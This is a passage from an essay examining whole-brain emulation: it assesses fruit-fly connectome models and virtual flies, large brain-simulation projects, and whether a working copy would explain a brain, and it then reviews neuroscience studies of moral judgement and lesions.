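The feeding neuron MN9 helps lift the fly's proboscis, the tube it eats with. When Shiu and colleagues stimulated the model's sugar-sensing neurons, MN9 fired in every run. When they randomly shuffled the connection strengths, it fired in only 1 of 100 runs. This is good evidence that the model's behaviour depends on the fly's wiring and not on the equations alone.

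They then compared the model with living flies. For each of 106 types of neuron, they bred flies in which red light activates that type, and checked whether the light made the flies lift the proboscis.

| | Flies lifted the proboscis | Flies didn't |
|---|---|---|
| Model predicted that they would | 10 types | 1 type |
| Model predicted that they wouldn't | 4 types | 91 types |

The model was right about 101 of the 106 types, or 95%. This may be the source of the 95% accuracy figure in press reports such as Futurism's *Researchers Upload Fly's Brain to Matrix, Let It Control Virtual Body*. The paper's overall figure is 91%, based on 164 testable predictions of several kinds, including whether silencing a certain neuron makes flies less likely to drink.

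Both figures make the model look better than it is, because most of the neuron types have no effect on the proboscis. Predicting "no effect" every time would have been right for 92 of the 106 types, or 87%. Shiu and colleagues acknowledge the problem and report that accuracy falls to 84% without this experiment. More impressively, the model picked out 10 of the 14 types that do lift the proboscis, with only one false alarm.

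The model also led to a discovery. Researchers had thought that one class of taste neuron attracted flies to low levels of salt, but in the model these neurons discouraged feeding. When Shiu and colleagues activated them in real flies, the flies were less likely to reach for weak sugar water.

Shiu and colleagues tested feeding and the grooming of the antennae, but not courtship, flight or learning, so none of these percentages measures how closely the model resembles a fly as a whole.

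### What the model leaves out

Every neuron in Shiu's model has the same threshold and timing, and the model leaves out their shapes. Its connections never change, so it can't learn. It has no hormones or neuromodulators, which are chemicals that alter how whole groups of neurons respond. It also lacks the direct electrical connections that some real neurons have. It has no hunger, although a real fly has to be hungry before sugar makes it extend its proboscis. No neuron in the model fires unless something stimulates it.

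That last simplification probably explains one of the model's mistakes. Activating a type of neuron called Phantom makes real flies extend the proboscis, but the model doesn't reproduce this. Phantom inhibits another neuron, Scapula, which inhibits one that drives MN9. Shiu and colleagues suspect that in a living fly, Phantom quietens Scapula and so frees the feeding circuit from inhibition. In the model, Scapula is already silent, so inhibiting it has no effect.

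The model also wrongly predicts that flies can feed without a type of neuron called Usnea. Shiu and colleagues suppressed a gene that these neurons use to make neuropeptides, a family of neuromodulators. This had the same effect as silencing the neurons, so Usnea probably depends on chemicals that the model leaves out.

Researchers even have to partly guess whether a connection excites or inhibits. Software uses each synapse's appearance under the microscope to predict which chemical it releases. One of those chemicals, glutamate, can either excite or inhibit in flies, and Shiu and colleagues assumed that it always inhibits. When they assumed instead that it excites, bitter tastes no longer suppressed feeding in the model.

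These omissions would matter far more in a copy of a person. A fly can taste sugar and extend its proboscis in a fraction of a second without learning anything, but the woman on the platform may have acted on what she had learned over her lifetime and on her mood that morning.

### Better maps of the fly

Shiu's map also left out the nerve cord, the insect equivalent of a spinal cord, which controls the legs and wings. Two maps published in 2026 include it. A team led by Harvard and Princeton laboratories published the first in June, according to SciTechDaily's *Scientists Mapped Every Neuron in a Fruit Fly*. The second, a map of a male fly, appeared in the journal *Cell* on 3 September, according to Live Science's *New map of a male fly central nervous system*.

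The preprint *Sexual dimorphism in the complete connectome* (Berg, Beckett and colleagues, 2025) had already described the male map. Seven electron microscopes took 13 months to photograph the tissue, and correcting the software's tracing took about 44 person-years. The map contains 166,691 neurons.

The map is complete in the sense that it includes nearly every neuron that anyone could trace. But only 40.1% of the connections the software detected have an identified neuron at both ends. The rest have a fragment at one or both ends that nobody has attached to a neuron. Earlier fly maps are similar or worse in this respect.

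Berg and colleagues compared their map of the male with existing maps of females. They found 7,205 types of neuron that look the same in both sexes, 114 that look different, 262 that only males have and 69 that only females have. Scientists who want to know why only males sing to attract a mate now have a short list of neuron types to investigate, but they still have to do the experiments.

### Flies in virtual bodies

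In March 2026 Eon Systems, a start-up where Shiu is a senior scientist, released a video of a simulated fly walking, grooming itself and drinking. Eon's co-founder Alex Wissner-Gross, quoted in Futurism, called this the "world's first embodiment of a whole-brain emulation that produces multiple behaviors". The Decoder's *Startup claims first full brain emulation of a fruit fly* pointed out that Eon had published the code for the 2024 brain model, but not yet for the new part, which connects that model to a body. Eon called the fly "still very much a work-in-progress" in a technical post on 10 March, *How the Eon Team Produced a Virtual Embodied Fly* (2026).

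Digitaltoo's *La mosca virtual con cerebro real* (2026) explains how the virtual fly's brain connects to its body. Every 15 milliseconds, software turns events in the virtual world, such as dust landing on an antenna, into input for particular sensory neurons. It then reads a handful of output neurons. Two types steer the fly, another sets its forward speed, and MN9 extends the proboscis. The body has 87 joints and comes from a separate project, NeuroMechFly.

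Digitaltoo's claim that nobody programmed the behaviour by hand is misleading. The brain model influences when the fly walks and which way it turns, but NeuroMechFly supplies the leg movements. Eon's engineers also chose by hand how strongly each output neuron affects the body.

The lifelike movement in the video is therefore weak evidence that the brain model is accurate. Janelia's *Artificial intelligence brings a virtual fly to life* describes another virtual fly that walks and flies realistically, controlled by an artificial neural network trained to imitate the movements of real flies. Eon did show that Shiu's model can steer a body in response to what happens around it, which is a useful step but well short of copying a fly.

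In September, the male connectome set off a craze for videos in which fly brains appeared to run the game *Doom*, control a robot or play *Beat Saber*, a game about slashing blocks in time to music. Mineault (2026), in *Are flies playing Beat Saber?*, examined the demonstrations whose code he could find. Most didn't run a full loop from sensation to movement. The *Beat Saber* fly hardly used what it saw, and its creator said he had trained it heavily on a single track and that it couldn't play others.

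Other hobbyists had trained a flexible program on top of the connectome, or used back-propagation to adjust the connectome itself until it did the task. Mineault enjoyed these projects but thought the connectome was "beside the point" in them. In his view, getting a full loop to work in an unaltered connectome is still a research problem.

### Blue Brain, the Human Brain Project and the mouse

The most famous attempts to simulate a mammal's brain began before anyone had mapped a fly's. In 2005 the neuroscientist Henry Markram started the Blue Brain Project at the Swiss Federal Institute of Technology in Lausanne, using an IBM supercomputer. In 2009 he said that a detailed artificial human brain was possible within ten years. In 2015 his team published a model of about 31,000 neurons, representing a third of a cubic millimetre of a young rat's cortex. They had no connectome for this tissue,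 so they estimated its wiring using rules drawn from samples. Blue Brain ended in 2024 without simulating a human brain.

Markram also led the Human Brain Project, which the European Union chose in 2013 as a ten-year flagship with a planned budget of about €1 billion. Its best-known aim was to simulate the human brain. In July 2014 more than 150 neuroscientists sent the European Commission an open letter threatening to boycott the project, and hundreds more later signed it. They complained that its leaders had cut much of the research on cognition, and that decisions were neither open nor independent. Many also thought it was far too early to simulate a whole brain.

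A mediation committee agreed with much of the criticism, and the project replaced its leadership in 2015. The project had produced a detailed atlas of the human brain, computers with brain-inspired chips, shared databases, and personalised brain models for planning epilepsy surgery by the time it ended in 2023. These results are valuable, but they aren't what the public had heard about in 2013.

Computers have since become much less of an obstacle. In November 2025, researchers from the Allen Institute in Seattle and several Japanese institutions presented a simulation of a whole mouse cortex, run on the Japanese supercomputer Fugaku. It had about 9 million neurons and 26 billion synapses and, unlike Shiu's fly simulation, modeled the neurons' shapes. But nobody has mapped the wiring of a whole mouse cortex, so the team estimated it from data on cell types and the connections between regions.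 The simulation therefore resembles mouse cortex in general but doesn't copy the cortex of any particular mouse.

The largest detailed map of the mouse brain's wiring covers a cubic millimetre of visual cortex, with about 120,000 neurons and 523 million synapses. Researchers had recorded many of the same neurons while the mouse watched videos, so the dataset includes both structure and activity from one animal, which is very rare. Current projects aim to map ten cubic millimetres, or 2–3% of the brain. The Decoder reports that Eon plans to emulate an entire mouse brain within two years, which seems very unlikely unless Eon does without a complete map.

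### From a fly to a person

The gap between computing power and knowledge is even clearer for the human brain. In 2024 Wenlian Lu, Jianfeng Feng and colleagues at Fudan University reported simulating up to 86 billion neurons, as many as a human brain has, on 14,012 graphics processors. They based the wiring on brain scans, which show thick bundles of fibres but not single neurons. The largest piece of human brain photographed in enough detail to see synapses is about a cubic millimetre. It contains roughly 16,000 neurons, and by 2025 researchers had fully checked only 104.

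Mapping has become much cheaper. The first worm map cost $16,500 per neuron, while recent work on young zebrafish cost about $100 per neuron. At that price, mapping a mouse brain would cost about $7 billion and a human brain about $8.6 trillion. *State of Brain Emulation 2025* (2025), a short summary of the report by Zanichelli and colleagues, projects that the price will fall to about $1 per neuron by 2030, which would bring the human map down to $86 billion. Mammals' neurons are larger and harder to trace than a young fish's, so the real price may be higher.

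A human brain has roughly a million times as many neurons as a fly's and about 30 million times the volume. Zanichelli and colleagues estimate that detailed images of a human brain would fill at least 2 zettabytes, or two billion one-terabyte drives, although the web edition of their report gives about half that.

The summary suggests that emulations of animals with fewer than a million neurons could be built within the decade for a few hundred million dollars. It puts a mouse project at over $1 billion and a human one at over $10 billion, at least a decade or so away. The human figure looks much too low, because the map alone would cost $86 billion even at $1 per neuron. The forecasters also want the field to grow, and one of the report's five authors, Shiu, owns shares in Eon.

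Zanichelli and colleagues think the main obstacle is a shortage of data. Better maps alone won't fix this. Researchers can take as long as they like to slice and map a dead brain, but they have to record activity in a living one, and they can't see deep into it without disturbing it. They may never be able to record every neuron in a mouse, let alone a person. Zanichelli and colleagues therefore propose studying small animals to learn how a neuron's structure and chemistry determine its activity, then using that knowledge to infer the activity that can't be recorded in larger brains.

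That plan needs a good deal of theory, and Zanichelli and colleagues say that nobody yet knows which biological details a faithful copy has to include. This only partly supports Dietrich and colleagues' doubts about copying a mind without understanding it, because knowing which parts are necessary is much less than understanding what they do together.

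## Does a working copy of a brain explain what the brain does?

A working copy of a brain wouldn't by itself explain what the brain does, but it would be an excellent subject for experiments that might. Dietrich and colleagues are more skeptical, arguing that "Emulation is not explanation." They write this about deep learning, which they think reveals little about human cognition however well it solves problems, but their surrounding argument applies to any machine as intelligent as a person.

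### Two claims in one slogan

Their complaint is that anyone who builds a mind in order to understand minds "gets the flow of information backwards". Set out in steps, the argument is:

1. Nobody can build a machine with human-level intelligence without already knowing how human intelligence works.
2. Anyone who already knows this can't learn it from the finished machine.
3. So nobody can find out how human intelligence works by building such a machine and then taking it apart.

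The slogan itself suggests a different argument, about owning a copy rather than building one:

1. To explain what a brain does, someone has to say which of its parts and processes matter and how they produce its behaviour.
2. Someone could own a perfect copy and be unable to say any of this.
3. So a copy is not an explanation.

If builders must understand a brain before they can copy it, nobody will ever have a copy that they don't understand. The argument that a working copy wouldn't explain the brain therefore matters only if builders can make one without understanding the brain first.

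### Can people copy what they don't understand?

Supporters of emulation say that they can copy a brain without fully understanding it. The philosopher Eric Mandelbaum, in *Everything and More*, quotes Anders Sandberg's assumption that "total understanding of the brain is not needed", only an understanding of its parts and how they interact. Mandelbaum is sceptical about emulation because nobody knows how much detail a copy would need, especially to reproduce conscious experience.

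People have already copied one complicated device roughly as Sandberg imagines. The MOS 6502 is a 1970s microprocessor that ran the Apple I computer, and Atari's games console used a nearly identical chip. *Could a Neuroscientist Understand a Microprocessor?* (Jonas and Kording, 2017) describes how a team called Visual6502 dissolved the chip's casing in hot sulphuric acid, photographed the silicon and traced the connections between its transistors, which are tiny switches. The resulting simulation can run *Donkey Kong*. The team had to know what a transistor does, but they could trace the wires without knowing what each one was for.

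Even so, they needed some theory to infer another 1,018 transistors from the circuit layout, because they couldn't photograph one layer of the chip. Brain modellers have far larger gaps in their data. *A Brief History of Simulation Neuroscience*, which defends the approach behind Blue Brain, accepts that nobody can build a digital brain "blindly". Modellers have to formulate principles, such as how neurons of different types connect, and use these to predict the data they lack.

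Modern AI is also a problem for the claim that builders must understand a system before they can build it. Engineers train large neural networks but can't explain how the finished networks do most things. Dietrich and colleagues could reply that none of these networks has a human-like psychology, but that doesn't show why giving them one would require complete understanding in advance.

The claim is therefore too strong. People who copy a brain will need to know how its parts behave, and enough about how brains are built to fill in what they can't observe, but they could know all that and still not know what a given circuit is for.

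### A worm's brain in a fly's body

People who can build a copy of a brain without understanding it need some way to tell that it is a copy. Matching the original's behavior is not enough. In *The digital sphinx*, Brunton, Abe and colleagues (2026) built a deliberately absurd counterexample, a simulated fly that walks using the nervous system of a worm. They posted the paper about two weeks after Eon Systems announced that it had "uploaded" a fly, according to The Transmitter's *‘Digital sphinx’ raises questions about connectome models*.

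The fly's body has 148 sensors, which measure the angles of its legs and body and how these are changing. The program mixes their signals at random and feeds them to the worm's 82 sensory neurons, regardless of whether those neurons normally detect touch, chemicals or something else. Activity then spreads through the worm's network of 302 neurons, whose connection strengths are set from the wiring map much as in Shiu's fly model. An artificial neural network called the decoder turns the activity of the worm's motor neurons into commands for 42 actuators in the fly's six legs.

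Brunton and colleagues trained only the decoder. They used deep reinforcement learning, which improves a network by trial and error, and rewarded it for moving the legs as real flies do. This produced highly realistic walking, in both the joint movements and the coordination between the legs. The activity of the worm's neurons rose and fell in regular cycles, but that was because signals from the stepping legs were driving it.

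They conclude that the decoder did all the learning. The worm's network just gave it a rich supply of changing signals, and they think a randomly connected network would have done equally well. Engineers already use random networks this way in reservoir computing, where they train only the part that reads the network's activity.

But Brunton and colleagues report no control conditions, such as a sphinx with random or shuffled wiring, so their statement about random networks is a prediction. *eLife* published *The digital sphinx* in August 2026 with three public reviews. The first reviewer asks for those comparisons and points out that imitating a short stretch of walking may not be a very complex task, in which case we can learn little about any model from its success. The editors nevertheless rated the work "valuable" and the evidence for its basic claim "solid".

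The other two reviewers wondered whether the worm's network was as irrelevant as it seemed. A worm crawls by bending rhythmically, and walking is rhythmic too, so the worm's wiring may have supplied a useful rhythm. The third reviewer therefore doubted that the model was "scientifically meaningless", and suspected that a worm's connectome would do worse at a task such as navigating by sight.

In *Whole-Brain Connectomic Graph Model Enables Whole-Body Locomotion Control in Fruit Fly*, Jin, Zhu and colleagues (2026) used a network based on a fly's connectome to control a fly's body, and compared it with rewired, random and ordinary artificial networks. The network with the real wiring did best, although the rewired one came close. This suggests that a fly's wiring can help a model learn to walk, but it doesn't show that the model's neurons do the same jobs as the fly's.

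The third reviewer also asked what would have happened if Brunton and colleagues had used a fly's connectome and connected its senses correctly, and whether anyone could have told from the trained model alone that it was meaningful. Its walking wouldn't have shown this, because the sphinx walks too. A better test is whether the model predicts something it wasn't trained on, such as how a living fly will behave when a certain neuron is silenced. Shiu's model of the fly brain passed many tests of this kind for feeding. Shiu told The Transmitter that his company's walking fly was "not a full blown copy".

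The sphinx is a problem for plans to judge emulations by their behaviour. In *Functional Tests Guide Complex “Fidelity“ Tradeoffs in Whole-Brain Emulation*, Linssen and Koene (2025) require an emulation to work internally as the original does, as Zanichelli and colleagues do, but they define its fidelity by how closely its behaviour matches the original's. They propose testing many skills as well as the network's activity, which would presumably expose the sphinx, though a walking test alone would not.

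Since the sphinx isn't a copy of a fly's brain, it can't show what a faithful copy would fail to explain.

### A perfect copy of a chip

The simulated microprocessor is a better test, because it reproduces the original almost perfectly and engineers know how the original works. The chip fetches an instruction from memory, decodes it and carries it out, for example by sending two stored numbers to a circuit that adds them. Jonas and Kording wanted to know whether someone using the standard methods of neuroscience could have discovered this process. They treated three games, *Donkey Kong*, *Space Invaders* and *Pitfall*, as behaviours of an animal.

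One standard method is the lesion study, in which researchers damage part of a brain and see what the animal can no longer do. Jonas and Kording disabled the chip's transistors one at a time by jamming each in the "on" position, then checked whether the chip could still draw the first frame of each game.

| Effect of disabling one transistor | Number of transistors |
|---|---|
| All three games still started | 1,565 |
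| One game failed to start | 186 |
| Two games failed to start | 200 |
| All three games failed to start | 1,560 |

(The figures add up to 3,511, though the chip has 3,510 of these transistors.)

No transistor is specialised for *Donkey Kong*, so it would be misleading to call some of the 186 "Donkey Kong transistors". Each helps with a simple operation, such as adding two digits, and a game fails if it happens to need that operation before its first frame. Testing three other games would probably have given different numbers.

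The other methods also found patterns. Some transistors switched more often when the latest pixel on the screen had a particular brightness, though none of them directly controlled brightness. Average activity in different areas of the chip had rhythms that looked like brain waves, but these were by-products of the computation. A statistical summary of the whole chip's activity picked out the clock and the signal that switches the chip between reading and writing memory. Jonas and Kording recognised these two signals by comparing the results with 25 signals whose purpose they already knew, but nobody has such a list for a brain.

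None of these methods showed how the chip is organised. A few transistors make a logic gate, several gates make an adder, and the adder works with other circuits to carry out an instruction. The methods described transistors singly, by area or all together, without testing for this hierarchy. The games also used many operations at once, so researchers couldn't tell from a failure which operation had gone wrong.

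Jonas and Kording acknowledge that the comparison with brains has limits. A chip has one type of transistor and a clock, while a brain has hundreds of types of neuron and works far more in parallel. They also used fairly traditional methods, and only on games that were starting up. They think they would have done better if they had chosen the instructions the chip ran, or had known that chips contain adders and looked for them. But even with a perfect copy and as much data as they wanted, they learned less about the chip than an engineering student knows, which is good evidence that someone can have a working copy of something without being able to explain it.

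### A model as complicated as the brain

One problem is that a faithful copy of a brain is as complicated as the original. Gerstner, Sprekeler and Deco (2012) point out that theorists can work out how a simple model behaves for all possible settings, but can only run a complex one at the settings they choose to try. Similarly, the formula for lift covers every speed a wing might fly at, including speeds that no pilot has flown in a test.

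Trying everything isn't practical either. Many systems have backups, so a fault may show only when two parts fail together. The number of pairs among the chip's 3,510 transistors is

(3,510 × 3,509) / 2 = 6,158,295

and there are about 7.2 billion groups of three. Shiu's fly model has about 8.1 billion pairs of neurons. Even if a computer tested them all, somebody would still have to make sense of billions of results.

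The neuroscientist Yadin Dudai and the philosopher Kathinka Evers, who were working on the Human Brain Project, observe in *To Simulate or Not to Simulate* (2014) that "simulation" means different things in different sciences and that people simulate for different purposes. According to *Brain simulation raises questions* (Medical Xpress, 2014), a press release from Evers's university, they say that many scientists take understanding a system to mean having a mental model that lets you predict how it would behave under different conditions. Neuroscientists have such models for only a few basic functions of the brain.

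By that standard, a scientist with a perfect copy might still understand very little, because she would depend on it for predictions she couldn't make herself. Dudai and Evers also question whether people can truly understand what they are about to build. One could object that this standard ties understanding too closely to what a person can hold in mind. Nobody can hold a whole climate model in mind, yet climate scientists learn a great deal from theirs. But they learn partly by changing one thing at a time and comparing the results, and someone has to decide which changes are worth making.

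Evers thinks a realistic simulation must include more than the brain. Her colleague Segerdahl (2014) explains that this is because the body and a changing environment, including other people, constantly alter the brain. She and Dudai call a brain shaped in this way the "experienced brain". If she is right, a copied brain contains the effects of its owner's experiences, but researchers may need to know what those experiences were to explain why the brain is as it is.

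### Experiments on a copy

The best reply to the critics is that researchers could learn how a copy works after they build it. They could pause it, alter one connection, and run it again from exactly the same state. They could then undo the change and try another. Researchers can't do this with a living brain, because it never returns to quite the same state and surgeons can't put back what they have cut out.

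*Learning from large scale neural simulations* distinguishes between using such a model's results to form new hypotheses about the brain and using the model as a source of data that ordinary experiments can't provide. Neither use assumes that the model explains the brain by itself. *Towards neuro-inspired symbolic models of cognition* quotes Dharmendra Modha and colleagues, who built large brain simulations, as saying that they don't realistically expect cognition to "spontaneously emerge" from one. They see a simulator as a tool for developing theories.

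Two of the sphinx's four makers, Brunton and John Tuthill, also led a study that uses a connectome this way. In *Connectome simulations identify a central pattern generator circuit for fly walking*, Pugliese, Chou and colleagues (2025) searched for the circuit that gives a fly's steps their rhythm. A central pattern generator produces a rhythmic output without needing a rhythmic input, unlike the worm network in the sphinx, which the moving legs drove in cycles. The simulation identifies a particular circuit, and experimenters can then check whether living flies use it.

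Researchers can discover only so much by experimenting on a copy. Romain Brette, in *What is computational neuroscience?*, contrasts brain simulation with the simulation of a nuclear explosion. Physicists simulate an explosion because they can't easily run the large-scale experiment. In neuroscience the large-scale experiment is easy, since anyone can watch an animal behave, and researchers simulate its brain to see the fine detail. But that detail can be right only if the original measurements were enough to determine it, so a virtual experiment can't reveal the effects of something the modellers left out. Such experiments are still useful, because people rarely see everything that follows from their data. For example, nobody looking at the fly's wiring had noticed that some salt-sensing neurons discourage feeding until Shiu's model predicted it.

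After an injury, for example, a real brain reorganises itself, sometimes enough for one region to take over from another, whereas the connections in Shiu's model never change. *Flagship Afterthoughts*, a look back at the Human Brain Project, questions whether there is reason to expect a digital brain to adapt to a lesion as a real one does. If the copy were a person, unlimited experiments on it would also be the sort of treatment that Bradley and Saad object to in the case of Emma.

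### The stair light

Even unlimited experiments can leave a question unanswered if they are all of one kind. Suppose a stair light has one switch at the bottom and another at the top, and is on when exactly one switch is up. Ann, Ben and Cara each build a box with three parts, P, Q and R, to control the light.

Ann's box is wired like the two-layer network that computes exclusive-or. P is active when at least one switch is up, Q is active when both are, and R turns on the lamp if P is active and Q isn't. In Ben's box, P is active when only the bottom switch is up, Q is active when only the top one is, and R turns on the lamp if P or Q is active. An experimenter who doesn't know how the boxes are wired removes the parts one at a time.

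| Part removed | Ann's box | Ben's box |
|---|---|---|
| P | Lamp never comes on | Lamp stays off when only the bottom switch is up |
| Q | Lamp is wrongly on when both switches are up | Lamp stays off when only the top switch is up |
| R | Lamp never comes on | Lamp never comes on |

If she records only whether the box still works properly, much as Jonas and Kording recorded whether a game started, she finds that all three parts are necessary in both boxes. She can tell the boxes apart only if she notes which switch positions go wrong.

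Even then, she can't discover by removing parts that Cara's box does arithmetic and Ann's doesn't. In Cara's box, P sends the number of switches that are up, which is 0, 1 or 2. Q sends 2 if both are up and 0 otherwise. R subtracts Q's number from P's and turns on the lamp if the answer is more than 0. With one switch up the answer is 1 − 0 = 1, and with both up it is 2 − 2 = 0, so the lamp behaves correctly. Without P, the answer is never more than 0, so the lamp never comes on. Without Q, the lamp is wrongly on when both switches are up. Ann's box has the same faults when those parts are removed. Removing several parts at once doesn't help, because any two parts include P or R, and removing either one keeps the lamp off in both boxes.

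### From a copy to an explanation

To get further, the experimenter needs a hypothesis. If she suspects that one of the boxes works by counting how many switches are up, she can measure P's signal with one switch up and then with both. The signal doubles in Cara's box and stays the same in Ann's. The measurement is easy, but she has no reason to choose it over any other until she thinks of counting.

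Jonas and Kording mention a stricter standard, under which researchers understand part of a system when they can describe its job exactly enough for someone to build an artificial replacement from the description. Copying the old part doesn't meet this standard, because anyone could do that without knowing what the part does. Suppose the experimenter thinks that Q only detects whether both switches are up, and replaces it with a detector that sends 1 if they are and 0 otherwise. Ann's box still works. In Cara's, the answer with both switches up is now 2 − 1 = 1, so the lamp comes on when it shouldn't, and the experimenter learns that her description was incomplete.

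She would also want to know what the light is for. The purpose of all three boxes is to let someone at either end of the stairs turn the lamp on or off by flipping one switch. That is an explanation at Marr's computational level, and a list of parts doesn't include it. She could work it out by watching people use the stairs, without opening a box.

A finding about a copied brain is only a prediction about the original, so it also has to be tested on the original. Shiu's team had to return to living flies to learn that their model was right about salt and wrong about Usnea. Someone with a copy of the woman who returned the wallet would have to start with rival explanations, such as habit or fear of a hidden camera, and work out what each predicts before deciding what to change in the copy.

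## What have studies of the brain shown about moral conduct?

Neuroscientists have found several parts of the brain that affect how people judge right and wrong. They know much less about how brains produce moral conduct, because most of their studies ask people about imaginary cases. People's conduct also depends on things outside the brain, such as how late they are running and how people in their society make a living.

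### The footbridge

In 2001 Joshua Greene and colleagues at Princeton published the brain-imaging study that started much of this research. They gave volunteers 60 dilemmas, some moral and some not. In the best known, a runaway trolley is about to kill five people, and you can divert it onto a side track where it will kill only one. In another, the only way to save the five is to push a large stranger off a footbridge into the trolley's path. Most people would divert the trolley but wouldn't push the stranger, although both acts kill one person to save five.

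Greene thought the difference was emotional. He called a dilemma "personal" if the proposed act was likely to cause serious bodily harm to particular people and did more than redirect an existing threat towards them. Pushing the stranger is personal, and diverting the trolley is impersonal. In each of two experiments, nine volunteers responded to dilemmas while a scanner measured blood oxygen in their brains, which rises where neurons have been active. Personal dilemmas produced more activity in regions that earlier studies had linked to emotion, and less in regions linked to working memory.

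This fits Greene's dual-process theory of moral judgement, which holds that quick emotional responses produce most "deontological" judgements, which forbid acts such as killing regardless of the good they might do. Slower reasoning, on this theory, produces most "utilitarian" judgements, which favour whatever does the most good overall. If so, people who approve of pushing the stranger should take longer to answer, because they have to overcome their first reaction. Greene's volunteers did take longer to approve of personal acts than to reject them.

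In 2009 Jonathan McGuire and three colleagues reanalysed the response times. They found that the delay came from a few dilemmas in which hardly anybody approved of the proposed act. Suppose ten people consider abandoning a baby because it is a nuisance, and all ten say no within 3 seconds. The same ten then consider smothering a baby whose crying would give away a group of people in hiding. Five say yes and five say no, and each of them takes 9 seconds. The average time for a "yes" is 9 seconds, while the average for a "no" is

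(10 × 3 + 5 × 9) / 15 = 5 seconds

In Greene's data, people appeared to take much longer to approve of an action in a moral dilemma than to reject it. The difference disappeared when McGuire and colleagues left out the dilemmas that almost everyone rejected. On the one dilemma that divided people, both answers took equally long.

Greene (2009), in *Dual-process morality and the personal/impersonal distinction*, replied that his critics had confused the theory with the distinction between personal and impersonal dilemmas. He thinks the theory can survive without the distinction, and pointed to newer evidence, including three studies of patients. Another problem with the distinction, according to *How Large Is the Role of Emotion in Judgments of Moral Dilemmas?*, is that all the personal dilemmas in the standard set seem to involve physical harm, compared with only half of the impersonal ones.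 The scans may therefore partly show how people respond to violence.

Researchers have since run many more imaging studies, though most are still small. *Neural Correlates of Moral Judgment in Dilemma Versus Non‐Dilemma Contexts* (Fu, Song and colleagues, 2026) pooled 50 of them, which averaged about 30 participants each. Some used dilemmas, and others used simpler cases, such as killing for money. Both kinds activated the medial prefrontal cortex, behind the middle of the forehead, and the temporoparietal junction, above and behind the ear. The paper also reported differences between the two kinds, but used a more lenient statistical threshold to find them, so the overlap is better supported than the differences.

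Neither region is specific to morality. People also use them when they remember their own lives or work out what somebody else is thinking. Imaging can't show whether activity in an "emotional" region causes a judgement or follows from it. Researchers need to see what happens when a region stops working to find that out.

### Patients who would push

*Damage to the prefrontal cortex increases utilitarian moral judgements* (Koenigs, Young and colleagues, 2007) studied six patients who, as adults, had suffered damage to the ventromedial prefrontal cortex, the lower middle part of the front of the brain. They had generally normal intelligence and still knew the ordinary rules of right and wrong, but their families and doctors reported severe loss of empathy, guilt and embarrassment. Most people's palms sweat slightly when they see pictures of disasters and mutilations, but the patients' palms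 sweated less.

The patients read 50 scenarios and said whether they would do what each one proposed, as did 12 healthy people and 12 people with damage elsewhere in the brain. The patients answered much like the others on the impersonal dilemmas and the nonmoral scenarios. Like everyone else, they refused every time to do things such as abandoning a baby to avoid the burden of caring for it.

The patients and healthy people differed on 13 harder dilemmas, in which hurting someone would save several others. The odds that a patient would approve were 4.7 times the odds for a healthy person. If a healthy person had a 40% chance of saying yes, a patient would have about a 76% chance. Koenigs and colleagues suggest that the patients were relying on the rules they knew, including not harming people and saving as many as possible. Without the usual feeling of horror to decide between these rules,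 the patients more often chose to save the larger number of people.

The figure of 4.7 is very rough because it comes from only six patients, but the direction of the result has held up well. *Reduced empathic concern leads to utilitarian moral judgments in trait alexithymia* lists nine other studies in which patients with frontal damage or a related dementia gave more utilitarian answers.

But loss of emotion doesn't explain everything these patients do. In the Ultimatum Game, one player proposes how to split a sum of money, and the other either accepts or leaves both with nothing. Patients with this damage reject unfair offers more often than other people do, giving up money apparently out of anger. Koenigs and colleagues think the same damage dulls people's feelings for others and makes them more irritable when provoked. *The role of social cognition in decision making* instead contrasts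 the players, who were making real decisions about money, with the people who read the dilemmas, who were only saying what ought to happen.

Damage to the hippocampus, which people need for forming memories and picturing scenes, has the opposite effect. *Hippocampal Damage Increases Deontological Responses during Moral Decision Making* (McCormick, Rosenthal and colleagues, 2016) reports that patients with this damage approved of sacrificing one person to save others less often than healthy people did, and that their skin showed more emotional arousal. One plausible explanation is that these patients can't easily picture the people they would save, so they respond only to the unpleasantness of the act.

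### Damage in infancy

Koenigs's patients had decades of moral education before they were injured. In 1999 Steven Anderson and colleagues described two young adults whose brains were damaged in infancy. A vehicle ran over one when she was 15 months old, and surgeons removed a brain tumour from the other when he was three months old. Both had damage to the prefrontal cortex and grew up in stable, middle-class homes with siblings who behaved normally. Yet both lied and stole persistently, were sometimes violent, and showed little remorse, and punishment made no lasting difference to their behaviour.

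Patients injured as adults often behave badly too, but they can usually explain what they should have done. Anderson's two patients did poorly even on tests of moral reasoning, as if they had never learned the rules.

Two people are a small sample, and a brain injury in infancy can affect a child in other ways, including how adults treat her. But later research points in the same direction. *The neurobiology of moral sense*, a review, links such early damage to severe antisocial behaviour that repeated attempts failed to correct. In 2014 Bradley Taber-Thomas and colleagues compared people who suffered this damage before adulthood with people who suffered it as adults. Those injured early were more willing to approve of breaking rules or hurting others for their own benefit, while those injured as adults rejected such acts as firmly as healthy people did.

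This part of the brain seems to matter for learning to take account of other people, and it matters in a different way once someone has learned. Engineers with a copy of the woman who returned the wallet could easily miss the region's role in learning. Switching it off in the copy wouldn't show them what it had done for her when she was four, because they would get something like a patient injured as an adult, who would probably still tell them that keeping the wallet was wrong.

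### Changing judgements with a magnet

Researchers can also briefly interfere with a healthy brain. In *Disruption of the right temporoparietal junction with transcranial magnetic stimulation*, Young, Camprodon and colleagues (2010) used magnetic pulses through the skull to disrupt the region that people use to work out what others believe and intend. They did this just before people made moral judgements in one experiment, and during the judgements in another. They also stimulated a control site.

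In one kind of scenario, a woman puts what she thinks is poison in a friend's coffee, but it is sugar and the friend is fine. Most people condemn her for trying. Young and colleagues found that people judged failed attempts like this more permissible when their right temporoparietal junction was disrupted, because they gave less weight to what the woman had meant to do.

Disrupting a brain region gives stronger evidence of cause than scanning it, because the same healthy people can make judgements with and without the disruption. But weighing intent depends on more than one region. *Comparing and Contrasting the Cognitive Effects of Hippocampal and Ventromedial Prefrontal Cortex*, a review, reports that patients with ventromedial damage also neglect intentions and judge mostly by the outcome. Young and colleagues studied how people judge someone else's act, which may have little to do with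 how they would act themselves.

### Lesions and crime

Crime is conduct, so people who start committing crimes after a brain injury might show more directly which parts of the brain keep others from doing so. *Lesion network localization of criminal behavior* (Darby, Horn and colleagues, 2018) collected 17 published cases of such people. Their injuries were in many different places, and no region was damaged in all 17.

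Darby and colleagues therefore looked for a network that the damaged places had in common. They marked each patient's injury on a standard map of the brain, then used scans of healthy people to find the regions whose activity normally rises and falls with activity at that spot. All 17 injuries were connected to the same network, which included regions involved in moral judgement, weighing up rewards and understanding other minds, but not those involved in empathy or self-control. Another 23 cases, in which the timing of the injury was less certain, gave the same result.

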